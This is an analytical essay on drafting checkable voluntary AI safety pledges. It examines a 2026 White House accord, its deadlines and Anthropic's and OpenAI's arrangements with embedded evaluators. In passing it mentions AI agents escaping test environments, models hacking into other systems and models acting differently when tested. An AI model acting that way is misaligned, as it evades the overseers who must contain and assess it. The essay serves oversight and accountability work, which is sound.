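A commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. It should be tailored to the companies that make it, written either for one company or for a named group of companies in one part of the industry, such as model developers. The public should be able to verify it, for instance through a report six months after signing in which each company lists what it did about each commitment. Wang and colleagues note that a later set of White House commitments, made in 2024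 to combat image-based sexual abuse, follows some of this advice, so companies will evidently sign commitments that follow some of it.

Someone drafting a clause also needs to know what to put in it. The failures of earlier pledges suggest eight parts.

| Part | What the clause should state | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Something people can see a company do, such as "publish" or "hire" | Nobody could tell what "empowering" a trust and safety team required |
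| Object | The models, systems or staff it applies to | OpenAI could argue that it owed no report on GPT-4.1 |
| Date | A day for the first act and an interval for later ones | Google published a model card 22 days after a release, and no clause made that late |
| Measure | A number or test that separates enough from too little | Any company could call its storage of model weights "appropriately secure" |
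| Evidence | The record that will show the act took place | Graders couldn't tell weak security from secrecy |
| Checker | An outsider who will see the evidence | Each Seoul signatory judges for itself whether a model's remaining risk is too high |
| Notice of changes | How long before a change the company will announce it | Anthropic can publish a new policy on the day it takes effect |
| Consequence | What the company will do if it fails | Mistral missed the Seoul deadline and still had no framework more than a year later |

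In a voluntary pledge, the consequence has to be something the company agrees to do, such as delaying a release or publishing an explanation signed by a director.

Outsiders can check whether a company keeps a pledge only if they can read it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration would not publish its new framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. People in the industry worried that companies the administration hadn't briefed would stay out because they knew too little about the framework.

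The clause on changes should cover withdrawal too. After the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 signatories of the White House commitments whether they still planned to keep them. Only some explicitly said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The White House text stated how long the companies intended the commitments to last but didn't require them to announce a withdrawal, so outsiders couldn't tell from a refusal to comment whether a company had withdrawn.

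### The four layers of the 2026 accord

The 2026 accord is one page long, plus a page for signatures. It opens with the companies' belief that each is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the next sentence, which states that this starts with "robust internal processes and controls". The promises come in four "layers of controls and audits", and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives the wording of each.

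| Layer | What each company promises | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | What makes a control "robust", and which areas it must cover besides cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats |
| Internal team | To "empower" a team that checks the controls and makes sure somebody fixes any problems | The team's size, its power to stop work, and how quickly a fix must follow |
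| Outside auditor | To "partner with" an independent auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended | What counts as independent, what the auditor may see, how often it reports and whether anyone else can read the report |
| Board committee | To designate an independent committee that oversees the other layers and receives their reports | Whom the committee is independent of, how often it meets and what it can order |

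The verb "empower" also appears in the vaguest sentence of the 2023 commitments. The accord is somewhat firmer because it at least gives the team a specific job.

The first layer could be a promise that a company's models will not break into other people's systems, or only a promise to have controls designed to prevent this. After the events of 2026, this is the ambiguity that matters most. A single break-in would break the first promise, but under the second it would show only that a control failed. The second reading fits the grammar better, because "to ensure" describes the purpose of the controls.

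The words "as intended" weaken the audit. Suppose a company plans to monitor 1% of what its agents do during training, and does so. Its auditor could truthfully report that the control is working as intended. The clause doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 1% is enough or whether the model is safe.

The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, but it doesn't define a frontier model, which even the 2023 commitments tried to do. It also gives Nvidia, which earns most of its money from chips, the same four duties as OpenAI. Wang and colleagues' second recommendation would mean separate terms for each kind of business.

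National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no government certification. The companies set no date for their first meeting on standards or for the first standard. They said "it may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time, but that wording doesn't commit anyone to supporting such a law.

### Its defenders and critics

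Some signatories were modest about the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg said much the same to reporters, but also wrote that it should give people more confidence in the technology. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. That fairly describes the accord's opening, but an outsider can't check whether a company has accepted responsibility.

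The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeats the usual argument for flexible rules and adds that an auditor with technical expertise can find flaws in a company's procedures before they cause harm. Companies can pick their auditors without waiting for a government to license any. If something still goes wrong, a court can use the record to distinguish a reckless company from an unlucky one. Cato also thinks the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking such a public promise.

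Much of this depends on details that the accord leaves out. A company that is free to choose its auditor can choose a lenient one, and a court can learn little from an audit that covered only what the company chose. It would also be hard to build a deception case on a word like "robust". Cato calls the companies' duties "explicit and clear", but asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are robust. It's hard to see how a duty can be clear if nobody knows who decides whether a company has met it.

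Cato's other concerns are more persuasive. It asks what would happen if a new developer never signed, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. It also warns that because the accord doesn't limit the government, officials could penalise companies with little justification. Vague wording can therefore hurt a signatory as well as its critics. A company that has made a specific promise can show that it kept it, even to a hostile administration.

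Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as saying that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm. If he is right, even a carefully drafted voluntary pledge would not be enough. But his objection applies equally to every voluntary pledge, so it doesn't help anyone choose between a vague one and a precise one.

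National Law Review considers outside audits more promising. Banks and public companies have long used independent auditors, on the principle that managers shouldn't be the only people who decide whether their own controls work. However, AI auditors don't yet have detailed standards like those that financial auditors follow.

### The dates added in December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met members of the White House task force. The table uses the White House statement as quoted by CNA and in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

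| Milestone | Date | What an outsider can check | What still depends on the company's judgement | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Nothing, unless the company identifies the team | Whether an existing team counts, and what it has the power to stop | The name of its head, its size and its written powers |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company or the auditor has announced it | Whether the auditor is independent, and what it examines | A dated statement by the auditor about its contract and access |
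| Announce a process for putting controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Whether the announcement appeared on time | What the process contains, and which areas it covers | The announcement itself |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls | 31 January 2027 | Nothing, unless the company publishes them | How high the minimum is | The dated text, with the auditor's confirmation that it is in force |
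| Convene an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | Nothing, unless the company reports the meeting | Whether to meet by then at all, and who counts as independent | The date, the members' names and a summary of their conclusions |

The announcement is the only milestone that outsiders can check from public information regardless of what else a company discloses, because if there is no announcement, the company has missed it. Hiring an auditor is the next easiest to check, since the auditor can confirm it was hired. A company could meet or miss the other three milestones without anyone outside knowing.

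The company would not break its word by missing the last one, the January 31 committee meeting, because the White House wrote that the companies "will aim to" hold it by then. Some news reports made this sound firmer. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) says the companies must hold the meeting. Anyone who wants to accuse a company in February should quote the White House, not the press. The same article says the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. Reuters' report doesn't mention this requirement, so it should be confirmed before anyone relies on it.

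The statement also changed the wording on break-ins. Under the accord, controls should stop models from accessing systems in "unintended" ways, but the December process addresses access in "unexpected" ways. A company that knows its agents sometimes escape from their test environment could argue that the next escape was unintended but not unexpected. The change may well be accidental, but a careful drafter would have repeated the original word. The process is also meant to cover "critical areas", which nobody has fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Semafor.

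The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Each company must hire its auditor by the end of December, but the minimum standards don't have to exist until a month later. An auditor that starts on time may have no standard to audit against in January except the company's existing practices.

The dates are still a clear improvement on the September text. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the companies had less than four weeks to meet the first deadlines. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to do its work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. If the count began that day, it ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last milestone. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability",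 among other subjects. That report would be a good place to record which companies met their dates, though nothing requires its writers to do so.

### The promise to embed outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a more demanding promise than the accord's third layer. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

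Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, explains why access matters in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers often see only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then a dangerous model may have been in use inside the company for months. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which a tester can't learn from the model alone. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

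Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like" access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the terms. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. METR can then tell the public what sort of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

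These terms do well on the drafting list because they specify an act, a checker and the evidence the public will get. Outsiders don't have to rely on Anthropic's account, because METR can contradict it. The terms also largely answer the confidentiality argument, since the evaluator can read the secret material and publish only its conclusions. A reader would still want to know how long the access lasts and whether Anthropic can end it early.

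Other evaluators have weaker terms. METR is the only one in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. "Anthropic has outside evaluators" could therefore mean different things, so a good pledge would specify the tier.

It is unclear whether six people are enough. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get teams of inspectors, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects the six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, leaving some things unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information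 Security called the arrangement exactly the oversight people had been asking for. The two views are compatible, because Krell also said he would rather have the arrangement than not.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's pledge.

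So the same agreements may satisfy the accord but fall short of the earlier pledge. OpenAI made the firmer pledge 17 days before it signed the looser accord, then measured itself against the accord. It calls the agreements a first phase, and the pledge, as Mowshowitz describes it, has no date, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken it. If Altman had added "by the end of the year", a critic could soon make a much simpler case that OpenAI had broken the pledge.

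### Choices that every drafter faces

A pledge can promise an action, such as hiring an auditor, or an outcome, such as models that never break into other systems. The public cares about the outcome, but a company can't guarantee it, and often only the company can tell whether it happened.

An outcome promise can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Suppose two companies each have ten break-ins in a year. One monitors well and finds nine, while the other monitors poorly and finds two. If critics count reported break-ins, the company with better monitoring looks more than four times as bad. It is usually better to promise to take an action and to report the outcome, with a date for each. The company then breaks its promise if it fails to monitor or report, and the public still learns how often the controls failed.

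Even if nobody knows the right threshold yet, a company can promise to publish one, along with the test for it, by a certain date and before testing the model. The main danger is that the company will move the threshold once it has seen the result. For example, xAI dropped several thresholds from its draft framework after Grok 4 had exceeded them. A clause can prevent this by letting the company tighten a threshold at any time but loosen it only after a notice period. The looser threshold would not apply to a model already in training.

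The drawback is that if a threshold turned out to be needlessly strict, the company would still have to apply it to one model. That seems acceptable, because a threshold that the company can relax at the last minute gives outsiders almost no assurance.

The hardest choice is between firm terms and many signatories. Six companies signed the accord, but so far only two have promised to embed evaluators. A pledge that many companies sign can set a minimum standard for the whole industry, and it reduces the fear that a careful company will lose business to a careless one. But the experiments by Malhotra and his co-authors suggest that modest voluntary programmes weaken demand for regulation most when every company joins, so a loose promise signed by every company may do more harm than a firm one signed by two.

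Drafters can avoid part of this problem by putting a short common text and a stricter optional part in the same document. Each company would sign one or both, and the public could see which had declined the stricter part. The accord could have put the four layers in the common text for all six companies and employee-level access in the optional part. Some companies might refuse to sign a document that made them look worse than their competitors, but their refusal would also be informative.

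### One clause of the accord, rewritten

The accord's third layer commits a company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A version that outsiders could check might read as follows.

> By 31 December 2026, the company will hire an outside evaluator that owns no shares in it. The company will publish the evaluator's name, team size and terms of access, and will give it the same access as the company's own risk assessment staff. Every six months, starting no later than 30 June 2027, the evaluator will stage at least 100 attempts to get models past the controls that keep them out of other organisations' systems. The attempts will cover every model above the computing threshold in California's SB 53 that the company is training, testing or using. Within 30 days of each assessment, the evaluator will publish how many attempts the controls stopped. The company may remove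 only customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built from what the evaluator publishes, and the evaluator may state publicly whether it agrees with the removals. Before each assessment, the company will publish the lowest result it will accept. If the result is worse, the company will release no new model until the evaluator confirms that the controls have improved. If the company misses a date, the chair of its board committee will publish the reason within seven days. The company will announce any loosening of these terms 90 days in advance, and no change will apply to an assessment that has begun.

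Much of this clause comes from what Anthropic has already agreed with METR, and the rule about shares comes from Anthropic's own description of an independent evaluator. The clause commits the company to taking certain actions and reporting the outcome. It sets the procedure for choosing a threshold but lets the company decide the number.

A perfect result is stronger evidence when it comes from more attempts. Controls that miss 14% of attempts still have about a 5% chance of stopping 20 in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect result from 20 attempts is weak evidence. With 100 attempts, controls that miss about 3% would have the same chance of a perfect result (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what a model would really do, which the evaluator would have to justify.

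The direct expense would be small. If six evaluators cost $400,000 each per year, the company would pay $2.4 million. That is about 0.5% of revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework under SB 53, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

Other drawbacks are more serious. A bad result would delay a release, possibly while competitors went ahead. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September shows that a large developer will sometimes accept such a delay, but OpenAI was free to decide otherwise. The company would also lose control over what the public learns and when. A published finding that its controls had failed would be useful to regulators and to investors who wanted to sue. Any false statement about the assessments would also be much easier to disprove than a claim to have "robust" controls.

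Choosing an evaluator would also be difficult. An evaluator that depends on the company's fees may be reluctant to embarrass it, so the clause would ideally limit how much of the evaluator's income comes from one developer. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and there may not be enough qualified people to serve all six signatories this closely. A government body could do the work instead, but the US government's testing centre has problems with independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre, which belongs to the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House has a stake in the results if it wants to show that its accord is working.

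Checkable promises would also benefit the companies that sign them. A company that passed could point to a result published by an assessor who was free to publish a worse one, which is much better evidence than its own assurance. It would also know in advance what it had to do, so critics and officials could not later decide that its controls had never been robust enough.
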